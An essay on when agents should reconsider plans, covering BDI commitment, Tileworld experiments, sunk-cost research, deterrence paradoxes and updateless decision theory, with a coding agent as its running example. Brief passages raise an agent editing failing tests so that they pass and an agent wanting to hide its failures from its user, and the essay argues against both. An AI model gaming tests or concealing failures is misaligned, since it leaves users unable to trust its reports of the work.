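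As *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007) explains, Holton counts a change of mind as weakness only when the person should not have revised. A runner who breaks an ankle and stays in bed isn't weak-willed. His definition therefore needs some account of when revision is reasonable, and Bratman's is an obvious candidate. Holton later conceded, in *What in the world is weakness of will?*, written with Joshua May, that it was rash to say people use "weakness of will" only for giving up resolutions too readily. That concession is about ordinary usage and doesn't affect his point about when persistence is rational.

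On Holton's definition, an agent that judges plan B better but keeps working on plan A isn't weak-willed, although it is acting against its judgement. *Strong-willed Akrasia* (Yao, 2017) discusses this combination. Whether such persistence is rational depends partly on what produced the judgement. Suppose a coding agent resolves not to edit the tests, but at hour six, with the tests still failing, it concludes that editing them is its best option. The edit has become more tempting, but the agent has learned nothing new about whether it is acceptable, so the agent should keep its resolution. Suppose instead that the agent had resolved to finish plan A, and then found that a library the plan depends on no longer exists. That discovery isn't a product of temptation, so the resolution gives the agent no reason to ignore it.

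Holton treats a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do something and a second-order one that protects the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) argues that the second can't provide this protection, because whatever tempts the agent to give up the first can equally tempt it to give up the second. Designers of a software agent can easily avoid this problem, at least for the tests, by making the files read-only.

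### Persistent goals and three kinds of commitment

AI researchers turned ideas like Bratman's into formal specifications for software agents. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), set out the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Their central notion is the persistent goal. An agent has φ as a persistent goal if:

- it believes that φ is not yet true;
- it has chosen that φ will be true later;
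- it will not give up this choice before it believes either that φ has come true or that φ never will.

An agent with the persistent goal of getting approach A to work can't drop it merely because something better has come up.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, distinguished three strategies of commitment (BDI stands for belief, desire and intention). A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it. A single-minded agent keeps it until it believes it has achieved it or no longer believes that it can. An open-minded agent keeps it until it believes it has achieved it or no longer has it as a goal. Their axiom for single-minded commitment is:

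INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) → inevitable[INTEND(inevitable ◇φ) U (BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ))]

Here ◇ means "eventually" and U means "until". The future branches, so something is inevitable if it holds on every branch and optional if it holds on at least one. Removing the part after ∨ gives blind commitment, and replacing the second BEL with GOAL gives open-minded commitment.

These axioms set how long an agent must keep an intention, while others determine when it must give one up. An agent must have anything it intends as a goal, and it must believe its goals are achievable, so it cannot keep intending to make A work once it stops believing that A can work.

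A blindly committed agent must keep its intention until it believes it has succeeded, and it can't keep the intention without believing that success is possible. So it can never conclude that A is hopeless. Rao and Georgeff also assume that no agent holds an intention forever, and they prove that a blindly committed agent will inevitably come to believe it has succeeded, whether or not it has.

The table applies the three strategies to an agent that intends to make approach A work.

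| Commitment to A | If it concludes that A cannot work | If it concludes that B is better but A might work |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | The axioms rule this conclusion out | Must continue with A |
| Single-minded | Must drop A | Must continue with A |
| Open-minded | Must drop A | May drop A, if A is no longer one of its goals |

A single-minded agent drops a plan only when the plan has succeeded or become impossible, and a plan judged to have failed often still has some chance of success. In the running example, A still has a 0.1 chance of success at hour six, so the agent's specification requires it to continue with A even after it correctly concludes that it should switch to B.

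So it matters what the agent is committed to. Rao and Georgeff allow φ to be either an action (a means) or a state of affairs (an end). An agent that is single-minded about producing working software and open-minded about approach A can drop A at hour six and keep the goal. It would keep the goal even if A were proven unworkable, because B might still achieve it. Rao and Georgeff describe the opposite mixture, an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means, as particularly interesting. Taken literally, their description means the agent could stop wanting the software and still continue with A.

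### Bold and cautious agents in the Tileworld

How much commitment works best is partly an empirical question. "Introducing The Tileworld" (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) described a simulated robot in a simulated world that changes unpredictably. Experimenters can adjust both to see which reasoning strategies suit which environments. "Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents" (Kinny and Georgeff, 1991) used a simplified version to compare bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents when it changed fast.

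Ten years later, Schut and Wooldridge tested both types in a similar world in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (2001). Holes appeared and disappeared on a 20-by-20 grid, and an agent scored by reaching one. The agents always headed for the nearest hole by the fastest route. Effectiveness was the share of the available score that an agent achieved. Schut and Wooldridge varied the world's rate of change from 1 to 80 and set planning time at 0, 1, 2 or 4 steps.

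Their program shows how an agent can have the right belief and not use it. On each cycle the agent observes its environment, updates its beliefs, and runs a function that decides whether to reconsider. It checks whether its plan is still sound only if that function returns true. Otherwise it executes the next step. A bold agent can therefore believe that a hole has disappeared and still keep walking to where it was.

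When planning took no time, the bold agent did better at low rates of change, and the cautious agent overtook it at a rate of about 28. Surprisingly, then, replanning can do harm even when it takes no time. The reason may be that the nearest hole isn't always the best target, so an agent that keeps switching to the nearest one can do worse. When planning took 4 steps, the delay hurt the cautious agent most, because it made a new plan after every move.

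Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent, which decides while running whether to reconsider. It carries on as long as

distance to its hole < (average distance to a square on the grid) / (estimated number of new holes since it last deliberated).

The agent tends to keep its plan when it is close to its target and to reconsider when many new holes have probably appeared. When planning took no time, it beat both other agents at every rate of change. When planning took 4 steps, it was about as effective as the bold agent but made far fewer moves.

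The adaptive agent reconsidered sooner when planning took longer, which is surprising if slow planning is a reason to plan less. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more of the world changes while the agent is planning. But their Tileworld rule has no penalty for planning, so it gave the agent no reason to plan less. The agent also didn't learn how fast its world changed. The researchers gave it that rate, which they assumed was constant, and proposed that future agents learn it through reinforcement learning.

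### When is a check worth its cost?

A rational agent should take into account the resources that deliberation uses. In *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, Schut and Wooldridge (2002) attribute one version of this principle to I. J. Good, who distinguished classical rationality from a "type II" rationality that maximises expected utility after accounting for those resources. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald made this more practical by treating deliberation as one more action. At each moment the agent has a default action, such as the next step of its plan, and it deliberates first only if the expected benefit outweighs the resources used.

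In the running example, switching to B is worth 38 and continuing with a failed A is worth −2, so catching the failure gains 40. Suppose a check costs 1, which is what twenty minutes of work costs the agent, and let p be its probability that A has failed. Checking is worthwhile if

40p > 1, or p > 0.025.

If p is 0.02, the agent should continue with A without checking. One time in fifty it will be executing a failed plan, but not checking is still the better policy. p rises the longer the agent goes without checking. If each step has a 0.5% chance of making A fail, p passes the threshold at the sixth step after the last check. A higher checking cost raises the threshold, to 0.25 if the cost is 10.

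This calculation compares checking now with never checking, so it can recommend a check when waiting a little would be better. It also assumes that the check is always right. Suppose the check catches every real failure but also condemns one sound plan in ten, and that switching away from a sound A loses 40. The agent should then check, and act on the result, only if

40p − 4(1 − p) > 1, or p > 0.114 (approximately).

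When the check is unreliable, the agent should leave its plan alone more often. It may also be right to ignore a result it already has. If p was 0.05 before the check, a "failed" result raises it only to about 0.34, so A is still more likely than not to be sound, and switching would lose about 12 points on average.

### After the agent has its answer

Cariani's *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* opens with lines from the television comedy *The Marvelous Mrs. Maisel*, in which a character tells Miriam that she should consider changing her mind, and then that she should change it. Bratman's argument gives a good reason to ignore the first piece of advice, but much less reason to ignore the second after reconsidering and concluding that it is right. By then the agent has already made the check and can't recover the resources it used, so the remaining choice is between 38 and −2.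 None of the Tileworld agents reconsidered and then ignored the answer, so those experiments don't support doing so.

Switching can have costs of its own, for example if colleagues have arranged their work around A. But the agent should have counted those when it compared the options. If they came to more than 40, B would not be better and A would not be a failed means. The agent may also know that A isn't worth continuing before it has worked out B, and working out B may take hours. Even then it can stop, which needs no new plan and is worth 2 more than continuing. (Commitments meant to influence others are a separate case, because their benefit can come from being predictable.)

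Distrust of one's own judgement is a better reason to continue, but an agent that takes its own unreliability into account will usually not conclude that its plan has failed. After a "failed" result from the unreliable check, it should believe that A is probably sound, so it can keep working on A without acting against its beliefs. The difficult case is an agent that is overconfident in its verdicts and can't correct for this. Its designers may know from thousands of earlier runs that it gives up too early, and build it to finish what it starts. It will then get better results on average, but on some runs it will keep executing a plan after correctly concluding that the plan has failed.

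## Does past investment give a reason to continue?

The agent has spent six hours on approach A, and many people in its position would feel that this was a reason to spend a seventh. Economists call those hours a sunk cost, meaning one that no present choice can recover, and teach in their textbooks that sunk costs should not affect the decision.

The argument takes one line of arithmetic. Let S be what the agent has already spent, and let v and c be the expected value and the future cost of an option. Counted from the start, the option is worth v − c − S. When the agent compares two options, S cancels:

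(v₁ − c₁ − S) − (v₂ − c₂ − S) = (v₁ − c₁) − (v₂ − c₂)

This is why counting the first six hours didn't change the order of the options in the earlier table. The algebra is correct, but it assumes that S has no effect on the other terms. Past investment might be evidence about the agent's chances, change which options it still has the resources for, or matter to it for its own sake. Defenders of "honouring" sunk costs (the philosopher Robert Nozick's neutral phrase) rely on at least one of these possibilities.

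### Experiments on people

In Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students took part in a role-playing exercise about a company's investments. Staw varied whether the student had made the first investment decision and whether it had turned out well or badly. Students invested the most additional money when they had made the first decision themselves and it had gone badly. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment.

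The finding has held up only partly. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021) reports a replication attempt in which the 365 participants showed no escalation and put more money into the more promising projects. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support.

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, tested people who were spending their own money. They sold season tickets at the Ohio University Theater to the first 60 people who asked for one, randomly charging each person $15 (the full price), $13, or $8. Over the first five plays, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discounted groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

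The design is good because everyone faced the same choice each evening and only the past payment differed. The result is less certain, because Arkes and Blumer had to drop six people who were buying as couples, and the early differences pass the usual 5% threshold only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

In their best-known study, Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline company that has spent $10 million on a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival starts selling a plane that is faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10% of the money to finish. When the company had spent nothing on the project and an employee suggested using its last $1 million to build such a plane, only 10 of 60 agreed.

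The second group may have expected a $1 million plane to be a poor one, so Arkes and Blumer raised its price to $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 agreed. This doesn't quite rule out a forward-looking explanation. The first group could get a $10 million plane for a further $1 million, which is a better bargain than either of the other offers, and a purely forward-looking person might agree for that reason.

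Arkes and Blumer also found that students who had already invested gave the finished plane a higher chance of financial success, 41 out of 100 on average against 34. This matters for an agent that has concluded its plan has failed. Some people who persist may never reach that conclusion, because the investment has already coloured their estimate. (Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether the rosier estimate led to the decision to continue or followed from it.)

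*Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2020) tested a case in which sticking with a past investment was harder to justify. People did real work to earn a lottery and could then swap it for a plainly better one, but 23% kept the worse one. The endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue what one already owns, accounted for only about a third of this.

### Why people do it

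Staw's explanation was self-justification, meaning that people invest more to show themselves or others that their first decision was sound. If he is right, the people who made the decision should persist most. When Arkes and Blumer retold the plane story about "Acme Airlines" instead of the student's own company, the share who would finish the plane fell from 85% to 64%. Ownership therefore had some effect, but 64% was still far above the 2 of 37 who thought Acme should start such a plane from nothing, even though the students had no decision of their own to justify.

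Arkes and Blumer thought that people dislike looking wasteful. If so, past spending should affect choices even when there is nothing left to win back. They asked students to imagine having cooked two identical TV dinners, one bought for $3 and one for $5, and being able to eat only one. Most had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and 2 the $3 dinner.

Another explanation is prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. In this account, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further loss hurts less than the one before. The economist Richard Thaler applied this to someone deciding whether to go to a football game in a blizzard. Suppose a loss of x hurts by √x, the blizzard counts as a loss of 16, and the game gives 4 units of pleasure. A person with a free ticket is indifferent, since 4 − √16 = 0. A person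 who paid 9 for the ticket goes, because going gives 4 − √(16 + 9) = −1 and staying at home gives −√9 = −3. The theory also predicts that people will gamble to avoid a certain loss, which could explain why they continue projects that might still succeed.

### Past spending as evidence

In *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue that it is often rational to respond to sunk costs because past spending carries information, people care about their reputation, and money and time are limited. In an earlier version of the paper, they explain that the amount an investor has spent without finishing is a clue to how much more they will have to spend, except in the special case where the chance of finishing is exactly the same at every stage.

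Suppose an agent is looking for a bug that is certainly in one of ten files, each equally likely. The first file has a 10% chance of containing it. After six clean files, the next one has a 25% chance, so the work already done is a reason to continue. Now suppose there was a 50% chance from the start that the bug was somewhere else entirely. Six clean files then lower the chance that the search will succeed from 50% to about 29% (0.2/0.7), but they raise the chance that the next file contains the bug from 5% to about 7%.

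Gwern's *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* collects many decisions that are called sunk-cost errors but may not be. One example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that gave the fallacy one of its names. The British government privately thought it was a commercial disaster, but political and legal obstacles kept both Britain and France from pulling out. Those obstacles were a cost of stopping, like the cancellation fee in the earlier example.

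Animals seem to ignore past investment, as they should. In a 1991 experiment that Gwern describes, mother mice with eight pups defended them from an intruder more fiercely than mothers with four. Some of the mothers with four had been caring for eight until a few hours earlier, but they fought no harder than the other mothers with four. How hard the mothers fought depended on how many pups they still had.

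Past spending is especially useful as evidence about whether to continue when someone has forgotten why they started. In *Mnemonomics*, Baliga and Ely treat the sunk cost effect as a good response to limited memory. An investor who has forgotten the reasons for starting a project can infer from a large investment that they were probably good. In their experiment, high sunk costs made people less eager to finish when they had normal access to the facts, but more eager when their memory was restricted. A language-model agent can easily be in this position after its context is compacted, with a summary that mentions six hours of work on an approach but not why it looked promising.

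### Caring about the past itself

In *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004), the philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that present actions can redeem past ones, which is a reason to continue that doesn't depend on evidence. Later success can't change what happened, but it can make an earlier sacrifice part of an achievement instead of a waste. Marginal Revolution's *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004) quotes an example in which other people have made great sacrifices for a valuable goal, and one would prefer that those sacrifices not be in vain. It is hard to call this preference irrational. Kauppinen's *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* (2020) accepts that caring about sunk costs is a mistake, but denies that an investment is sunk while one can still change its significance.

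Redemption generally requires success, though, so it gives only limited reason to continue a failing plan. In the running example, switching to B is worth 40 points more than continuing with A, which has a 0.1 chance of success. Let R be the value of redeeming the six hours, and suppose that only A's success would redeem them. The agent should then continue only if 0.1R > 40, so R must exceed 400, four times the value of success itself. If B isn't available, R need only exceed 20, which is more plausible. B might also redeem the six hours, if what the agent learned from A helps B succeed.

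Doody argues in *The Sunk Cost "Fallacy" Is Not a Fallacy* that people honour sunk costs to hide what he calls diachronic misfortune. A person has suffered this if their decisions led to an outcome worse, by their own standards, than one they could have reached by deciding differently. If someone buys a $100 opera ticket and stays at home, anyone can see that they would have been better off not buying it. If they go, nobody can tell that they would rather be at home.

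Doody contrasts this with renting an expensive raincoat for a camping trip that turns out to be sunny. Everyone can see the weather, so wearing the coat would hide nothing, and people feel no urge to put it on. A simple dislike of waste doesn't explain the difference, because leaving the coat in the bag wastes it too.

Doody argues that the wish to hide such failures is reasonable for social creatures, who need others to see them as predictable and competent teammates. On his account, people have come to want a flattering history for its own sake, much as they enjoy artificial sweetener though it has no calories. He allows that other considerations can outweigh this wish. His argument makes the behaviour understandable more than it recommends it, because the opera-goer has still given up a pleasant evening to protect a story that isn't true.

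Nozick saw honouring sunk costs as a useful tool. If you know you hate to waste a ticket, you can buy one on Friday to make sure you go to the concert on Saturday, when you may feel lazy. You can also show the ticket to a sceptical friend as proof that you will go, as the Prindle Institute (2022) points out. Doody notes the objection that this shows the tendency is good to have, but not that the ticket is a good reason to go once Saturday arrives. Nozick's notion of symbolic utility suggests a more direct reason. An act can be valuable for what it stands for, so finishing a project might be worth something because it expresses that you are a person who finishes things.

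### An agent with no reputation or pride

Several of these defences barely apply to an agent that no one is judging and that doesn't care how it looks. Doody's is the clearest case. If an agent did come to want to hide its failures, its user would have good reason to want that desire removed, because the user needs to know when A isn't working. The argument from reputation doesn't apply either, nor does Nozick's symbolic reason unless the agent values what finishing stands for. Buying a ticket to control one's later self is a way of committing in advance, and engineers can bind a program more directly.

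Kelly's defence could still apply. Since a value function can score a whole history, a designer could award extra points for histories in which early effort eventually pays off. There would be nothing incoherent about such an agent, though it's hard to see why anyone would build one. A more natural case is an agent working for somebody else. A novelist who has spent three years on a draft may want help finishing it, even if a fresh book would probably be better, and an assistant that serves the novelist's wishes should give those three years some weight. (Whether language models pick up a concern for sunk costs from human writing is a question for experiments.)

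Limits on time and money apply to any agent. An agent that has used six of its ten hours can consider only approaches that fit into the remaining four. If approach B needed five, the agent would have to rule it out, however good it looked. But this constraint depends on the hours left, which the ordinary forward-looking calculation already includes.

### Counting the evidence twice

Treating past spending as evidence about a plan also doesn't require pride or a reputation, so it is the best defence most artificial agents have for considering past investment. The evidence can help them judge the plan, but it gives them no reason to ignore a judgement that already takes it into account.

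Suppose that compaction has removed the agent's notes and B is unavailable. Judging from the files alone, the agent puts the odds of A succeeding at 1 to 19, a 5% chance. It then learns that it chose to spend six hours on A, and estimates that it was twice as likely to do so if A was going to work than if A was going to fail. This doubles the odds to 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. The break-even chance is 12%, so the agent should stop. If it doubles the odds again because six hours is a lot to throw away, it counts the same six hours twice, gets 4 to 19, or about 17%, and carries on.

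An agent that judged from the files alone that A had failed had good reason to check again when it learned about the six hours. If it has checked again and still thinks A has failed, the hours give it no further evidence.

Kelly's and Doody's defences concern what outcomes are worth, and here too it matters what the agent has already counted. If the agent cares about redeeming its earlier work and included that when it compared A with B, its conclusion that B is better already takes that value into account. If it compared only the chances of passing the tests, it left out something it values and doesn't yet know whether A is a failed means.

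## Can a commitment made in advance require acting on a policy that has failed?

Some plans work only because other people expect the agent to carry them out. A threat is the clearest example. If a country's rivals believe it will strike back against any attack, they are less likely to attack it. But if an attack comes anyway, striking back may only add to the damage. The country then has to decide whether to carry out a threat that has already failed to prevent an attack.

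The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that someone who wants to deter an opponent can benefit from having fewer options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy can't hope to frighten it into retreating. Bratman argued for keeping a plan because reconsidering it takes effort. In Schelling's cases, the agent may have plenty of time to reconsider, and the benefit of commitment comes from what others expect it to do.

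Suppose an opponent is deciding whether to attack an agent. The agent would lose 100 if attacked and another 50 if it retaliated. The opponent can tell whether the agent would retaliate, so bluffing would not work.

| | Chance of attack | Loss if the attack comes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| Sincere threat | 0.1 | 150 | 15 |

The threat saves the agent 35 on average. It is worth making if it brings the chance of attack below 1/3, because 150 × 1/3 = 50.

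One time in ten, the attack comes despite the threat. The agent has lost 100 and can either do nothing or retaliate, which would raise its total loss to 150. Assume the agent and the attacker will never meet again and nobody else is watching, so retaliation has no further benefit. The attack is a bad outcome of a policy that was the best choice in advance. But the retaliation the policy now prescribes is a failed means, because it would leave the agent 50 worse off than doing nothing.

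### Right to threaten, wrong to retaliate

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) considered a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because its rival would probably discover a bluff through leaks or espionage. Retaliating would kill millions of innocent people and might destroy the human race. Kavka concluded that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

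We usually judge an intention by the intended act, because an intention rarely has other important effects. A deterrent intention is unusual because it also affects what other people do, and if it works, the agent never has occasion to act on it.

Kavka thought that a rational and morally good agent couldn't form this intention to retaliate. The agent knows that it would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate, and pledging to do so, however firmly, doesn't change those reasons. To form the intention, it would have to make itself less good, perhaps through a re-education programme that it hopes will leave it willing to retaliate. Kavka compared this to handing control of the retaliation to a vengeful person or a machine programmed to retaliate automatically, except that the agent hands control to its own future self.

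David Gauthier disagreed in 1984. He argued that if it was rational to form the intention, it is rational to carry it out. In his view, the agent should retaliate after the attack if it still thinks making the threat was rational given what it knew at the time.

David Lewis sided with Kavka in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). Gauthier had said that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy can't consistently reject the actions it requires. Lewis saw no inconsistency, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different actions. He thought the agent should form the intention but not retaliate, even though forming the intention may cause it to retaliate.

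Derek Parfit took a similar view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using an example of Schelling's. A robber threatens to harm a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Parfit thought that taking the drug was rational, but that the man's actions under its influence were still irrational.

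These philosophers largely agree about which disposition would serve the agent best before the attack. An agent with a fixed disposition to retaliate will retaliate whichever of them is right, but their disagreement matters for an agent that acts on its own judgement of what is rational. If such an agent agrees with Lewis, it won't retaliate, and an opponent that foresees this has no reason to take its threat seriously.

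Lewis considered the objection that giving yourself an intention may require giving yourself a desire to fulfil it, so that fulfilling it serves one of your desires. He replied that this makes retaliation rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire may not fit with the rest of what you want. Similarly, developers who trained an agent to value retaliation for its own sake would have changed its goal. Retaliating might then no longer be a failed means for that agent, and by its new goal the act could be worth 50.

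Kavka and Lewis thought real cases of this kind were rare. An agent can often bluff or leave its opponent unsure what it will do. But an AI might be in this position more often than a government, because its opponent might have a copy of its code.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case with no threat and no victim, in which a billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You don't have to drink it to get the money, which will be in your account hours before the time to drink if you have the intention at midnight. You can't fool the billionaire about your intentions.

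Once you have the money, you have no reason to drink. If you know this tonight, it's hard to see how you can intend to drink tomorrow. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers agree that an ordinary rational agent couldn't form the intention simply by deciding to, even with an excellent reason to form it.

Gauthier (1994) argues in *Assure and Threaten* that you should form the intention to drink the toxin and then drink it. Suppose you could convince the billionaire by spending the night tied to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin. A million dollars would be worth the miserable night and the day's illness. Making up your mind to drink would get you the same money without the bad night, so Gauthier thinks it must be rational too. But the couch example only shows that it is rational to *arrange* to drink. Once you are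 tied down, you have no decision left to make, whereas someone who has only made up their mind must still choose whether to drink.

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice also recommends drinking. McClennen distinguished three ways of choosing over time. A myopic chooser makes plans without considering whether it will later want to follow them. A sophisticated chooser adopts only plans that it predicts it will be willing to follow. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and later follows it because that is the plan it adopted. The sophisticated chooser foresees that it won't drink, so it never forms the intention and gets nothing. The resolute chooser forms the intention, receives the million dollars, and drinks.

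McClennen mainly argues that resolute choosers do better by their own standards. That is a strong reason to be resolute, but a critic can accept it and still agree with Parfit that drinking the toxin is irrational once the money has arrived. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises both Gauthier's and McClennen's accounts of how rationally forming an intention relates to rationally acting on it.

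### Why Gauthier changed his mind about threats

Although Gauthier would drink the toxin, by 1994 he no longer thought that an agent should normally carry out a failed threat. He still thought that an agent should keep some assurances that no longer benefit him. In his example, two farmers can help each other with the harvest, and the one who needs help first assures the other that he will return it. The first farmer plans to sell his farm and retire to Florida soon afterwards, so he will gain nothing by keeping his word. Gauthier thinks he should keep it anyway, because the assurance has already worked and he is still better off than if he had never given it. With a threat, the question of carrying it out arises only after it has failed.

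Gauthier therefore held that an agent should act on an earlier commitment only if, when the time comes, it expects to do better than if it had never made the commitment. Drinking the toxin passes this test, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Retaliating in the deterrence example fails, because it leaves the agent with a loss of 150, compared with an expected loss of 50 if it had made no threat. But if the agent knows in advance that it won't retaliate, it can't make the threat sincerely, so it gives up the saving of 35 that the threat would have brought on average.

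The test also rules out some useful assurances. In another of Gauthier's examples, exchanging help is worth 8 to him with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise, while working alone is worth 5. Committing to an exchange is therefore worth 6.4 on average. But if he is unlucky, returning the help leaves him worse off than if he had never offered to, so by his own test he shouldn't return it. His neighbour foresees this and expects only 8 from helping, compared with 9 from working alone. The neighbour refuses, and Gauthier gets 5 instead of an expected 6.4.

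Gauthier's solution is to apply the test to general policies. Suppose the agent expects 20 encounters like the one in the deterrence example and adopts a policy of threatening retaliation in each and retaliating if attacked. If two attacks come, it loses 300, while without the policy it would have expected to lose 1,000. By Gauthier's test, it should retaliate both times, because even after retaliating it is better off than if it had never adopted the policy.

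He still rejects what he calls apocalyptic threats. Suppose that in one encounter the agent could reduce the chance of attack to 0.001 by making a threat that it would lose 10,000 by carrying out. Its expected loss would be 10.1, less than the 15 from the ordinary threat. But if the threat failed, the agent would lose far more by carrying it out than the 700 it expects to save over all 20 encounters. A rational agent wouldn't carry out the threat, so it can't sincerely make it.

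Gauthier explains his change of mind by saying that an agent learns from a failed threat that it was wrong to believe threatening was its best course of action. But the agent in our example already knew that the attack had one chance in ten of happening anyway. Its threat turned out badly, which doesn't show that making it was a mistake. Gauthier concedes that no account of rational choice can guarantee results that look best from every point in time.

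### Choosing a policy without updating

Some decision theorists respond by choosing one point in time and judging everything from there. The computer engineer Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory on the forum LessWrong in 2009. An ordinary agent uses what it has observed to rule out some possible worlds, then chooses the act with the best results in those that remain. Dai's agent also considers how its response would affect the worlds that its observation has ruled out. In a later version of the theory, it chooses a complete policy, with a response for every observation it might make:

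π* = argmax Σ V(h) · P₀(h | π)

This is the earlier formula for the expected value of a policy, with the probabilities fixed at P₀, the ones the agent had at some earlier standpoint. The agent keeps using them to judge policies whatever it observes later.

In Vladimir Nesov's counterfactual mugging, also from 2009, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it gives you $10,000 only if it predicts that you would have paid $100 on tails. The coin lands tails, and the predictor asks for the $100. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays.

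Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed a related theory, functional decision theory, in a 2017 paper. They think an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output of that function would have the best results. In one of their examples, Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to town only if you will pay $1,000 once you get there. The driver can read your face well enough to know whether you will. In town you no longer need the driver, but if you were an agent that wouldn't pay, the driver would have left you in the desert. The driver's prediction depends on the same function that makes your decision in town, so under functional decision theory you should pay.

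Both theories can recommend retaliation in the deterrence example if the agent chooses a whole policy from a standpoint before the attack. A policy of retaliating has an expected loss of 15, compared with 50 for a policy of not retaliating. The agent then avoids Kavka's problem about forming the intention without having to corrupt itself, because its normal way of making decisions recommends retaliation.

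The recommendation to retaliate depends on the opponent responding to the agent's actual policy. If the opponent attacks or holds back because of a rumour about the agent, retaliating does nothing to reduce the chance of attack. An ordinary agent can also object that it knows the attack has happened, so by retaliating it loses 50 for the sake of a peaceful outcome that it knows it didn't get. Defenders reply that agents willing to accept this loss suffer fewer attacks.

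### Bad luck or a bad policy?

The attack alone doesn't show that the policy was a mistake. Suppose instead that the agent learns its threat reduces the chance of attack only from 0.5 to 0.4. The threat then has an expected loss of 0.4 × 150 = 60, which is 10 worse than making no threat. The policy isn't worth adopting if the chance of attack under the threat is above 1/3.

An updateless agent can use this discovery even though it goes on judging policies by its earlier probabilities, because a policy can specify a different response for each thing the agent might learn. Suppose the agent initially thought there was an 80% chance that its opponent was ordinary and a 20% chance that it was stubborn. A threat reduces the chance of attack to 0.025 for an ordinary opponent but only to 0.4 for a stubborn one, so the average is still 0.1, as in the original example. Now suppose the agent will find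 out which kind of opponent it faces before the opponent decides whether to attack.

- If the agent threatens both kinds and always retaliates, its expected loss is 0.8 × 0.025 × 150 + 0.2 × 0.4 × 150 = 15.
- If it withdraws the threat whenever its opponent is stubborn, its expected loss is 0.8 × 0.025 × 150 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 13.

Withdrawing the threat against stubborn opponents is better even by the agent's original probabilities. An updateless agent would therefore choose this policy at the outset and would stop threatening when it learned that its opponent was stubborn.

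This changes if ordinary opponents can pretend to be stubborn. An opponent that succeeds faces no threat, and the agent's expected loss against it rises from 3.75 to 50. If more than about 5% of ordinary opponents can do this, the agent does better by ignoring signs of stubbornness and always retaliating. It may then retaliate against an opponent that really is stubborn, to deter others that would otherwise pretend.

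The standpoint matters because it sets these probabilities. If the agent originally put the chance of a stubborn opponent at 1%, it should ignore signs of stubbornness once about 0.2% of ordinary opponents can fake them. If 1% was badly wrong, an agent that judges from its original standpoint will keep applying a policy based on that error, while one that judges from a later standpoint, after learning how common stubborn opponents are, may choose differently.

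The agent may also have failed to think of stubborn opponents at all. Nicolas Macé and colleagues proposed open-minded updatelessness for such cases in 2023. When their agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it revises its earlier probabilities to include that possibility, then chooses its policy again. It doesn't revise them for ordinary evidence, such as an attack. In our example, this agent would still retaliate if it had simply been unlucky, but it could drop a threat that had looked good only because the agent had overlooked something.

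This comes close to separating a bad outcome from a policy that was never worth adopting. However, it requires the agent to decide what probability it would have given to a possibility it hadn't thought of. An opponent could also try to talk the agent out of its commitments by suggesting possibilities that favour surrender.

### Racing to commit

An agent can benefit from committing early if its commitments influence other agents. Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem in 2019. Suppose the opponent commits first to attacking no matter what the agent threatens. A threat to retaliate no longer deters the attack, so an agent that learns of this commitment should not make the threat. If the agent commits to retaliating first, the opponent has a reason to back down. Each side therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done, and even before it has thought carefully.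 If both do so, the opponent attacks, the agent retaliates, and both end up worse off than if they had waited.

Updatelessness may not prevent this conflict. An updateless agent can behave as if it had committed itself long ago, so two such agents can end up in the same conflict without either having made an explicit commitment. They also have to choose how early a standpoint to judge from. An earlier standpoint makes an agent harder to exploit, but leaves it relying on probabilities it formed when it knew less.

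Martín Soto argued in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that no general rule removes this trade-off. Information can help an agent make better decisions, but others can take advantage of the agent if they know it will respond to information. How much it should respond depends on who it will meet, which it has to learn or guess.

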